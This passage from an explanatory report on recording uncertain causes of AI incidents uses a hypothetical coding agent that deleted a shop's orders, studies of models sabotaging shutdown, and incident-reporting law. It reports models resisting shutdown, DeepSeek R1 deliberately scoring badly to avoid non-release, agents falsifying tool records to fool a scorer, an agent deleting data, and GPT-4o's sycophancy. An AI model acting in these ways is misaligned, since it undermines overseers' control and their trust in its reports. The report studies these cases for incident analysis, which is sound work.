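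Supporters of the method could object that most of the trained analysts did not really use it. Only five followed the central rule of adding up just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the consistent evidence as well. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) also had participants who failed to apply the method properly. The objection is fair against the claim that the method itself fails, but it offers little reassurance to an organisation choosing a procedure, because its staff would probably get no more than half a day's training either.

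Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do no better on real problems, which are much messier. However, their trial gave everyone the four hypotheses, so it could not test whether the method helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. This is where one would expect a written list of rivals to help in incident records, if it has any benefit, because in most of the errors in the Swiss hospital study, doctors had never considered the correct diagnosis.

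Listing rival explanations and looking for evidence that distinguishes between them take little enough effort to keep as part of incident recording. The rule of counting inconsistencies is much harder to justify, because it ignores base rates and treats a slight mismatch too much like a near-impossibility.

### Categories from drug safety

People who assess suspected drug reactions have a similar task and mostly use words instead of numbers. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which manages the WHO's global collection of reports on these reactions, have six standard categories. Each describes how strongly a case links a drug to what happened to the patient.

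| WHO-UMC category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient's response to stopping the drug makes sense. The event is a specific, recognised one, and if necessary it returned when the patient took the drug again |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient responded reasonably to stopping the drug |
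| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or someone is already examining additional data |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it |

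The last two categories are the most useful to borrow, because an AI record would usually call both "unknown". "Conditional" means that an answer may still come, while "unassessable" means that none is expected. A good conditional entry would say what the answer depends on. The shop's case is conditional as long as someone can still run the logged start. If the supplier withdraws that version of the tool first, whether the rule reached the model may become unassessable, however serious the deletion was.

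An AI incident would rarely meet the conditions for "certain". Giving a patient the drug again resembles rerunning an agent, but a rare failure can easily not recur, as the previous section's arithmetic showed. Stopping the drug resembles a rollback, which may remove several possible causes at once.

Assessors can interpret words such as "plausible" and "reasonable" differently. Studies have often found poor agreement among experts judging the same suspected reactions, although results vary with the method and the cases. A shared vocabulary makes such disagreements easier to see, but it doesn't resolve them. If two people assess an AI incident, they should choose their categories separately and the record should keep both, because "one probable, one possible" is more informative than a compromise reached in a meeting.

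### When software proposes the cause

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a monitoring service called CloudWatch. According to AWS's *Understanding AI-derived facts in incident reports*, the service uses AI to search a customer's logs and performance data for patterns, generate several competing explanations and rank them by probability. In one example, processor use rises above 90 per cent about 15 minutes before an application slows down. The possible explanations are too little computing capacity, a memory leak (a program that fails to release memory it no longer needs) and an inefficient algorithm triggered by certain inputs.

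A person has to verify any of these explanations before it can enter the incident report as a "fact". The checks include comparing the explanation with the known behaviour of AWS services and with past incidents, and seeing whether other methods of analysis give the same result. Requiring a person to approve the change from hypothesis to fact is a good rule, especially because AI readers so readily accepted agents' own accounts in the Hugging Face investigation.

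The word "fact" is a weaker choice. AWS defines these facts as information that its AI considers "objectively true or highly probable", which covers both observations and well-supported guesses. It advises customers to treat them as informed starting points, not definitive conclusions, but someone who reads only the incident report won't see that advice.

One of AWS's examples is "Database connection pool exhaustion preceded the incident by 8 minutes". (A connection pool is the limited set of connections an application uses to reach its database.) The timing is an observation that an engineer can check in the logs. The suggestion that the exhaustion caused the incident is a hypothesis, and checking the timing does not confirm it. AWS warns that correlation may not be causation, that the real cause may lie outside the data it collects, and that its AI can perform poorly on unfamiliar failures.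 It would be safer to leave a confirmed explanation in the hypothesis part, with the name of the person who confirmed it and the test they used. The AI Incident Database does separate "known" from "potential" in its technical labels.

### Putting numbers on the deletion

CloudWatch ranks its hypotheses by probability, and people can do the same by hand. Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change such probabilities. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability someone gives it before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To get the updated probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E, one multiplies the two and divides by the total for all the hypotheses:

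P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

Suppose an engineer at the shop chooses the priors in the table below. The evidence is that the transcript contains no command that opens DATA_RULES.md. Opening that file was the most obvious way for the model to learn the rule, so the engineer gives this evidence a likelihood of only 0.05 under the hypothesis that the model knew the rule.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
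|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.48 |
| Faulty tool output | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.36 |
| Known prohibition ignored | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Something not listed | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.415 | 1.00, apart from rounding |

For example, 0.200 divided by 0.415 is about 0.48. The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because only their ratios matter. Doubling all four would also double the total, so the final column would stay the same.

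The evidence almost rules out the theory that the agent knowingly broke the rule. It is equally likely whether the agent misread an instruction or received faulty tool output, so the odds between those two explanations are still 4 to 3.

Now suppose the developer tells the agent that the orders were real, and it apologises at length. A model that apologises whenever a user reports serious damage would do so whatever had caused the deletion, so the apology has no bearing on the cause, though it may well be the most memorable part of the transcript. If the likelihood of an apology is 0.9 under all four hypotheses, every product and the total shrink by a tenth, and the updated probabilities don't change. The same is true of any other likelihood that is equal for all four.

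A colleague who has seen other agents disregard written rules might start from different priors: 0.2 for a misread instruction, 0.15 for faulty tool output, 0.5 for a known prohibition ignored and 0.15 for something not listed. Multiplying these by the same likelihoods gives 0.100, 0.075, 0.025 and 0.045. Dividing each by their sum, 0.245, gives updated probabilities of about 0.41, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.18.

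The evidence has cut both people's odds of an ignored rule against a misread instruction by a factor of ten, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 40 for the engineer, and from 5 to 2 down to 1 to 4 for the colleague. They now agree on the most likely explanation, but their probabilities that the agent knowingly broke the rule still differ by a factor of more than eight. That difference could affect what they do, because someone might reasonably stop investigating a 1 per cent possibility, but probably not a 10 per cent one when the agent still has access to the database.

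The likelihoods are matters of judgement too. If the colleague thinks the tool might load the rules file by itself, the missing command is less surprising. Raising the likelihood from 0.05 to 0.3 would leave the probability of an ignored rule at only 0.07 for the engineer, but would put it at 0.41 for the colleague, ahead of every other explanation. So the conclusion depends heavily on a fact about the tool that neither of them has checked. They could do the logged start instead of arguing about priors. This arithmetic is probably most useful for showing which missing fact matters most.

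Writing "48 per cent misread instruction" in the record is a poor use of the calculation. The second digit is meaningless because it comes from guesses that nobody would claim are accurate to within ten percentage points. The likelihood for "something not listed" is especially uncertain, because no one can say how probable the evidence is under an unspecified explanation. An honest entry would read "misread instruction or faulty tool output more likely; known breach 1 to 10 per cent on two people's priors, higher if the tool loads the rules file". Anyone who wants to include the calculation can attach it.

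Another numerical error, harder to notice, is to multiply in evidence that adds nothing new. Two searches of the same transcript for the same file name are one piece of evidence, and counting them twice would wrongly cut the probability of an ignored rule tenfold again.

The rule also assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, but real causes often combine. Aditya and Gerson give an example in *Why did my model do that?*. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. In 65 per cent of runs, the model disclosed the problem to investors without being told to. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35 per cent. Removing legal concerns or the risk to investors had smaller effects, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent only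 when they removed several of these together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had a small effect, and only after they had removed other motives.

Assigning those motives percentages that had to add up to 100 would have given a wrong picture even with perfect evidence. At the shop, a vague instruction and a misleading description of the database could both have contributed. Whoever keeps the record can add a row for "both" to the table, or move the two causes to the list of contributing factors and estimate separately how much each one mattered.

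### Models that would not shut down

A dispute over rival explanations began in 2025, when the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The explanation that made headlines was a "survival drive".

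Google DeepMind researchers suspected a simpler explanation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they point out that the user had set the maths problems as well as permitting the shutdown, so a model could not follow both instructions. They rebuilt the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

With no advance notice of a shutdown, Gemini complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs. When the instructions mentioned a possible shutdown and told it to comply, this rose to 84 per cent. When they also made clear that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, it was 100 per cent. It stayed there when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced. They got the same result from o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. (By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean runs put the rate of resistance below about 0.3 per cent, for that wording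 and that setting.)

These figures somewhat overstate the original problem because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including a quick look at the files, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The researchers also changed two things at once when they clarified which instruction took priority and told Gemini to keep issuing commands. They added the second change because Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from explaining how to comply rather than from clarifying which instruction took priority.

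In a further test, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This is probably the best evidence against a general drive to survive, which should operate even after the task is finished. The result does not help decide between ambiguous instructions and the explanation that Palisade preferred.

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer wording, including a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that this reduced resistance in most cases, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sabotaged the shutdown, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade concluded that ambiguity and survival behaviour could not fully explain the resistance. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which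 rewards models for completing tasks and may teach some of them to put that ahead of following instructions.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's. It took this as further evidence that small differences in instructions matter a great deal. That is reasonable, but it makes the ambiguity hypothesis harder to test, because no result could count against the hypothesis if every instruction that fails is considered not clear enough. Few people would find Palisade's sentence ambiguous. Google DeepMind also didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so an obvious next step would be to run Google DeepMind's exact instructions on that model.

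The self-preservation hypothesis has a matching weakness. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model may reason that staying on helps with its task, yet give this reasoning less weight than an explicit order. Clear instructions would then end the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the researchers replied that this motive is narrow and depends on the current task, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a broader one. The two seem to agree on most of what the models did. They disagree about how worrying it is that a model will obstruct a shutdown to finish maths problems, and rerunning the experiment would not settle that disagreement.

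Later work has supported the ambiguity explanation for some models. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, used Palisade's code and found that o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. It never resisted in another 100 runs with Google DeepMind's clarified instructions. The result is a useful independent check, but o4-mini was not one of the models in dispute.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, treat the shutdown case as solved and report a similar one. They told DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, that it would not be released if it scored above 50 per cent on an arithmetic test, and it deliberately did badly in about 60 per cent of runs. After they clarified what the user wanted, the rate fell to between 4 and 7 per cent. They conclude that confusion was the cause. However, their changes also involved marking the passage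 about the consequences as meant for developers only, or moving it into a list of past edits. A model that did care about being released might pay less attention to the threat in that form, so both explanations predict some fall. (The advisers on this work, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind test, so it is not a fully independent view of the dispute.)

The results of the largest study are compatible with both kinds of explanation. For *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 simulated settings where they could act against their operators' wishes, for instance by deleting messages that proposed restricting them. The institute randomly varied 12 features of the settings. Six of these, such as a conflict with the operators or a threat to the model's continued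 operation, were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

Strategic features accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour, and for 30 to 70 per cent in many individual models. UK AISI takes this as partial support for the view that such behaviour reflects genuine misalignment, but it also says choosing different features could have changed the split. It can't yet tell why a conflict of goals increases misbehaviour. The model may be pursuing its own aim, or the conflict may simply draw its attention to the option of deleting messages.

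Self-preservation therefore remains a possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reached much the same view from two other experiments. Both pointed towards self-preservation, but their scenarios made the threat to the model very obvious, so role-playing and instruction-following could also explain the results. Neither tested for quieter behaviour, such as a model hiding its abilities or acquiring resources long before anyone threatened to switch it off.

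## First reports, revisions and closing a record

An organisation investigating a suspected failure has less freedom than researchers, who can keep testing why a model obstructs a shutdown for as long as they have funding. Customers and regulators may expect a report within days, often before anyone has run the test that would distinguish between the remaining explanations, and the organisation eventually has to stop investigating. It can report early and close the record honestly if it issues its reports in dated versions and allows "cause undetermined" as a final status.

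### A month of changes at the shop

On the afternoon of the deletion, the online shop sends a first report to the supplier of its coding tool. It contains the observations, their confidence labels and the table of hypotheses. It gives the cause as "not yet known", and the shop promises another report by 15 September. Every version has the same ID number so the supplier doesn't mistake the second report for a second deletion.

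From then on, whoever changes an entry logs the old version, the new one and the reason.

| Date | Entry | Old version | New version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Newer orders still missing | About 60, estimated | 57, known | The web team matched every payment to an order |
| 11 September | What the tool sent to the model | Conditional on the logged start | Unassessable | The supplier had replaced version 3.2 the day before and kept no copy |
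| 2 October | Misread instruction | Not tested | Evidence for | On version 3.3, the agent deleted orders in 9 of 300 runs with the original instruction, and in none of 300 runs that named the two test tables |
| 6 October | Status | Open | Closed, cause undetermined | Nobody could name another test that would separate the explanations |

If the instruction's wording made no difference, each of the nine deletions would have been equally likely to occur in either set of runs, and the chance of all nine occurring with the original wording would be (1/2)^9, or 1 in 512. So the vague instruction almost certainly raises the risk on version 3.3, and it probably did on 8 September too. But version 3.2 may also have given the model a misleading description of the database, and nobody can check that any more. The shop therefore lists the instruction as a contributing factor and leaves the cause undetermined.

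The log also shows a mistake by the shop, which put off the logged start until the supplier had withdrawn the version it needed.

A log like this shows anyone who acted on an earlier version which entries have changed since. Claude's users had no such log in September 2025, so they had to compare Anthropic's status page with its postmortem to find out that two issues had become three.

### How aviation reports in stages

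Under ICAO's Annex 13, a country investigating an accident to an aircraft of more than 2,250 kilograms normally has 30 days to send a preliminary report to the other countries concerned. The report is meant to share early data quickly, so it need not name a cause. If investigators find something that directly affects safety, they must pass it on at once. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. If it takes longer, the country publishes an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Investigators must reopen a closed case if new and significant evidence appears.

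On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled over and crashed while approaching Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated for 21 months and reported that it could not find conclusive evidence to explain the crash. The two explanations it considered most likely were a malfunction in the controls that turn or roll the aircraft and an unusually severe air disturbance.

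In September 1994 another 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. In June 1996 the pilots of a third, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, briefly lost control of its rudder but landed safely, so investigators could interview them and examine an intact aircraft. Tests showed that a valve in the rudder's control unit could jam so that the rudder moved opposite to the pilots' command. In March 2001 the NTSB amended its report on Flight 585 and named such a jam as the most likely explanation.

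The NTSB's 1992 report was useful because it named the explanations that were still open, which gave other investigators much more to work with than "cause undetermined" by itself. If the NTSB had settled on the weather, the report would have looked more complete, but other investigators would have had less reason to connect it with the later cases.

### What the law requires about cause

Several laws now require staged reports about AI. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines in the EU AI Act and in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models. The table compares them with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and the practices that three US agencies published in October 2026.

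| Rules | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
| EU code of practice (general-purpose models) | The same, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | An update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved; a final report within 60 days of that |
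| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An amended report, if the developer chooses |
| US agencies' practices | No deadline; voluntary | An after-action report |

Article 73's deadlines set the latest time by which a provider must report. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Requiring less certainty in these cases is sensible because delay does more harm.

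The link is between the system and the harm. Suppose a hospital's triage system wrongly sends a patient home and the patient dies. The provider can report a likely link the next day without knowing whether bad training data, a software update or a staff member's typing error produced the wrong advice. Article 73 leaves that question for the investigation. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule would have helped the shop, whose supplier replaced the tool before anyone could test it.

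Providers may not have to comply with Article 73 for some time. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its formal start date may not have changed. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

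Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that divides this reporting into stages. The Commission's template requires only a likely cause at first, but under the code the developer must provide a root cause analysis within 60 days of the incident being resolved. An incident may be resolved, in the sense that the harm has stopped, long before anyone can explain it. The deadline would then pass with the cause still unknown, and a developer might report its best guess instead. The Commission could prevent this by accepting "undetermined", with a list of the tests done, as a valid analysis.

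SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to CalMatters (2025), requires the least information about cause. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). The developer never has to explain why the model behaved as it did. This avoids premature conclusions, but it also lets a developer meet its duty with one brief statement and never return to the question of cause.

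New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. That leaves open how long a company may take to make that determination.

### Definitions that depend on motive

Someone filling in a report may have to judge what caused an incident even when the form doesn't ask, if the law defines reportable incidents by their cause. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes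 more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". To know whether it must report, the company therefore has to judge whether the model deceived or made a mistake, and what any deception was for. The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company still unsure about the model's motive could argue that it has discovered an odd event but not yet a critical safety incident.

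SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so the phrase could be read more practically, as describing conduct. On that reading, a model that writes a false log entry has used a deceptive technique, whether it meant to deceive anyone or had learned in training that such entries earn rewards. An investigator could confirm the false entry from the tool records within days. But the words "to subvert" still suggest a purpose, so a company's lawyers could dispute this reading.

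Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, which reports his remark, also quotes a statement from the office that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow was probably right about the parts of the definition that require harm. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies need to report it only when physical harm occurs.

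The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. Agents had falsified some of their own tool records during an evaluation meant to test their hacking skills, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as the developer's "monitoring", and people could disagree about whether the episode demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local does not report how the office weighed these points.

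Even if the clause did apply, OpenAI would have had to report possible deception before outsiders had examined it in order to meet the deadline. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, and fifteen days from then was 4 August. Wijk and colleagues did not publish their findings on what the agents said they were doing until late August. SB 53 allows such an early report, since a developer may amend it later, but a definition that depends on motive gives the developer a reason to wait.

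OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the same incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI. New York's RAISE Act will not close the gap, because its final version adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

The October practices have a similar difficulty. The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by their operator. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor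 an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent follows malicious text hidden on a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the event is not a control incident.

The distinction makes sense, because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different repair from one that exceeds its task unprompted. But responders often cannot draw it on the first day. An agent that has just emailed a customer list to a stranger may have read hidden instructions on any of 200 web pages. According to an Arabic summary in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust objects that investigators usually don't know the agent's intent at the time, but have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing identities, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the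 practical point is sound.

NIST may make the same distinction in its general guidance. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A team that does not yet know which kind of incident it has should start with both.

The practices are voluntary, so a mistaken classification carries no penalty. They also invite reports of near misses. The wording will matter more if it becomes law. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to widen the list of reportable incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wants the list to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". "Loss of control" is partly an explanation, so the agencies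 would still have to specify what someone must observe for an incident to count.

OpenAI has suggested wording closer to this. In the post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposes that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. A reporting duty with the same trigger would cover what happened at Hugging Face without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive, misaligned or confused. But the trigger is narrow, and it would bind the company proposing it. It would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which bypassed no security and revealed no secrets. GovAI proposes a broader duty to report that includes near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

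### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering model

OpenAI's public account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a first explanation can be correct but incomplete. The company released the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce this behavior. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

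On 29 April OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The post gave one main reason why the model had become supportive but insincere: OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May and was more detailed and more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes might together have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

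OpenAI also revised its account of the decision to release. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with users looked good, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns and later said this was "the wrong call".

Someone who acted only on the April post would have changed how OpenAI weighs feedback. The May post, published three days later, led to other repairs, such as letting problems with a model's behaviour block a release and giving more weight to what testers report.

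The May post has most of what a good follow-up needs. It gives the dates, hedges the causes and states what is missing. A change log would have made it easier to use, because a reader has to compare the two posts to discover that "short-term feedback" had become one of several interacting changes, and that nobody had withdrawn the first explanation. One line would have been enough: "29 April: too much weight on short-term feedback. 2 May: now one of several possible contributing factors."

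By the time either post appeared, OpenAI had already restored the old model, which stopped the flattery without showing which change had mattered.

### Does an open cause excuse delay?

Some readers will suspect that waiting to draw conclusions benefits companies. A company can justify a late report by saying it is still investigating, and it can avoid admitting fault if it never finds the cause.

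Delays in 2026 make the suspicion reasonable. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists some of them: a false police tip went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach from May.

In the Philadelphia case, not knowing the cause can explain very little of the delay in telling the police. Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip, and for the first 72 of those days nobody at the company knew about the problem. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks. The police needed to know that the model had invented a witness, so that no detective would look for one, but they didn't need to know why. Organisations should record both the date of detection and the date on which each affected party was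 told, because late detection and late notification have different remedies.

Containing a failure and explaining it are separate jobs. Containing it means stopping it and preventing it from recurring while people investigate. The October practices treat this as urgent and call for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop gave a reason for such speed, warning that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

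These steps can be taken before the cause is known, but they can destroy evidence of it. The practices therefore also tell operators to preserve the model's weights, environment and logs, including tool calls that the system rejected. For incidents during training, they warn against a recovery that makes future bad behaviour harder to detect. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround had a similar effect in ordinary software, hiding a second bug for eight months.

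Containment should also be stricter while the cause is unknown. If the shop knew that the vague instruction alone was to blame, it could tell its staff to name the tables. Since it doesn't know, it has to take away the agent's permission to delete tables, which prevents the deletion under every explanation, including one that nobody has listed. The developer then has to delete test data by hand. A company that has to accept wider restrictions until it finds the cause has a reason to keep looking.

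The Boeing 737 is a hard case for this argument. After 1992 a rudder fault was still a possible explanation for the Flight 585 crash, and 737s kept flying. Early in 1994 the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to fit an improved valve but gave them five years, and Flight 427 crashed that September. To guard fully against every open explanation, the regulator would have had to ground one of the world's most widely used airliners on a suspicion. Taking a permission away from a shop's coding agent causes very little disruption by comparison. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use at work would be closer to grounding the 737, and in that case the organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept and say who accepted it.

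### Whether it shields a company

An undetermined cause also gives a company only limited protection in court. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". To prove this, the state would need evidence of what OpenAI knew and which safeguards it had, but not of why the agents acted as they did.

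The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. This claim belongs in an incident record as a hypothesis attributed to Bonta, because he speaks for one side of a lawsuit and is confidently asserting a single cause. The state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" also deserves some caution, because events often seem more predictable after they happen. Either claim may still turn out to be right.

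Companies have better ways to keep an incident's cause from the public than recording it as "unknown", and these are available even when the cause is firmly established. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The emergency office will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but the text of the law on Counsel Stack requires the summary to be anonymised and aggregated. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege can keep the results confidential.

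SB 53 offers some protection against dishonest claims of uncertainty. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer is therefore safe if an honest first guess turns out wrong, but might break the rule by writing "unknown" to conceal a known cause. The rule covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to most incident records.

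GovAI recommends going further, with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers make the repairs they promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed an independent investigation agency in 2024, modelled partly on those in transport. An outside investigator is the most direct remedy for evasion because the company would no longer decide alone when to stop looking for a cause. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require anyone to appoint one.

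GovAI also suggests a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports. Companies could then be more willing to write "unknown" in a first report, but they could also use the protection to shield themselves from accountability, as critics fear. Protecting only what a company discloses by the deadline, and only if it keeps sending the promised updates, would be safer.

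### Owners, dates and closing criteria

Most organisations will never face an outside investigator, so they need ways to hold themselves to an open question. The simplest is to give each unfinished task a named owner, a date and a condition for finishing it. The shop could have written this on the day of the deletion:

| Task | Owner | Due | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent another deletion | Developer | 8 September | The database refuses a delete command sent from the agent's account |
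| Do the logged start | Engineer | 9 September | The log is saved, or the supplier confirms that the version is gone |
| Recover the missing orders | Web team | 11 September | Every payment matches an order |
| Choose between the explanations | Engineer, with the shop's owner as reviewer | 6 October | One explanation is at least "probable", or nobody can name a further test worth its cost |

If the logged start had had an owner and a date, the shop would probably have done it before the supplier changed the tool. Someone other than the engineer should review the last task, because the engineer may be tired of the case or attached to a theory.

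*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that a clean restart does not show that an organisation has resolved a failure. It says the organisation should show that it withdrew the affected access, inspected the environment, reproduced the failure where that was safe, and tested its new controls against a comparable challenge. These are good criteria, although a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs may never reappear. Developers can still test a control without waiting for the model to misbehave. For example, the shop's developer can send the delete command from the agent's account and see whether the database rejects it. The October practices similarly suggest replaying the steps of the incident to verify that the stronger controls would have caught it.

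An organisation should meet stricter conditions to close a record if it hasn't found the cause. For each explanation on the list, the record needs either a test result or the reason nobody can run the test. The controls have to work whichever explanation is true. A named person has to accept the remaining risk. Under the October practices, operators should also document that risk before they restart an agent. Finally, the organisation has to keep the evidence after the investigation ends so that it can reopen the record later.

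The shop's last entry could read: "We closed this record on 6 October 2026 with the cause undetermined. A vague instruction contributed. A misleading description of the database is also possible, but that can no longer be tested. The agent is not allowed to delete tables. We will reopen this record if an agent deletes anything unexpected or the supplier finds a copy of version 3.2. The developer will do the next check on 6 January 2027."

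## How public AI incident databases record uncertain causes

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) usually have only a few news articles about someone else's system, whereas the shop had a database log, a transcript and the results of 600 test runs when it closed its record. The journalists may not have asked how the system works, and the company may never explain what went wrong. But people use the database to find out which failures recur, so its editors need a way to record likely causes without presenting them as established.

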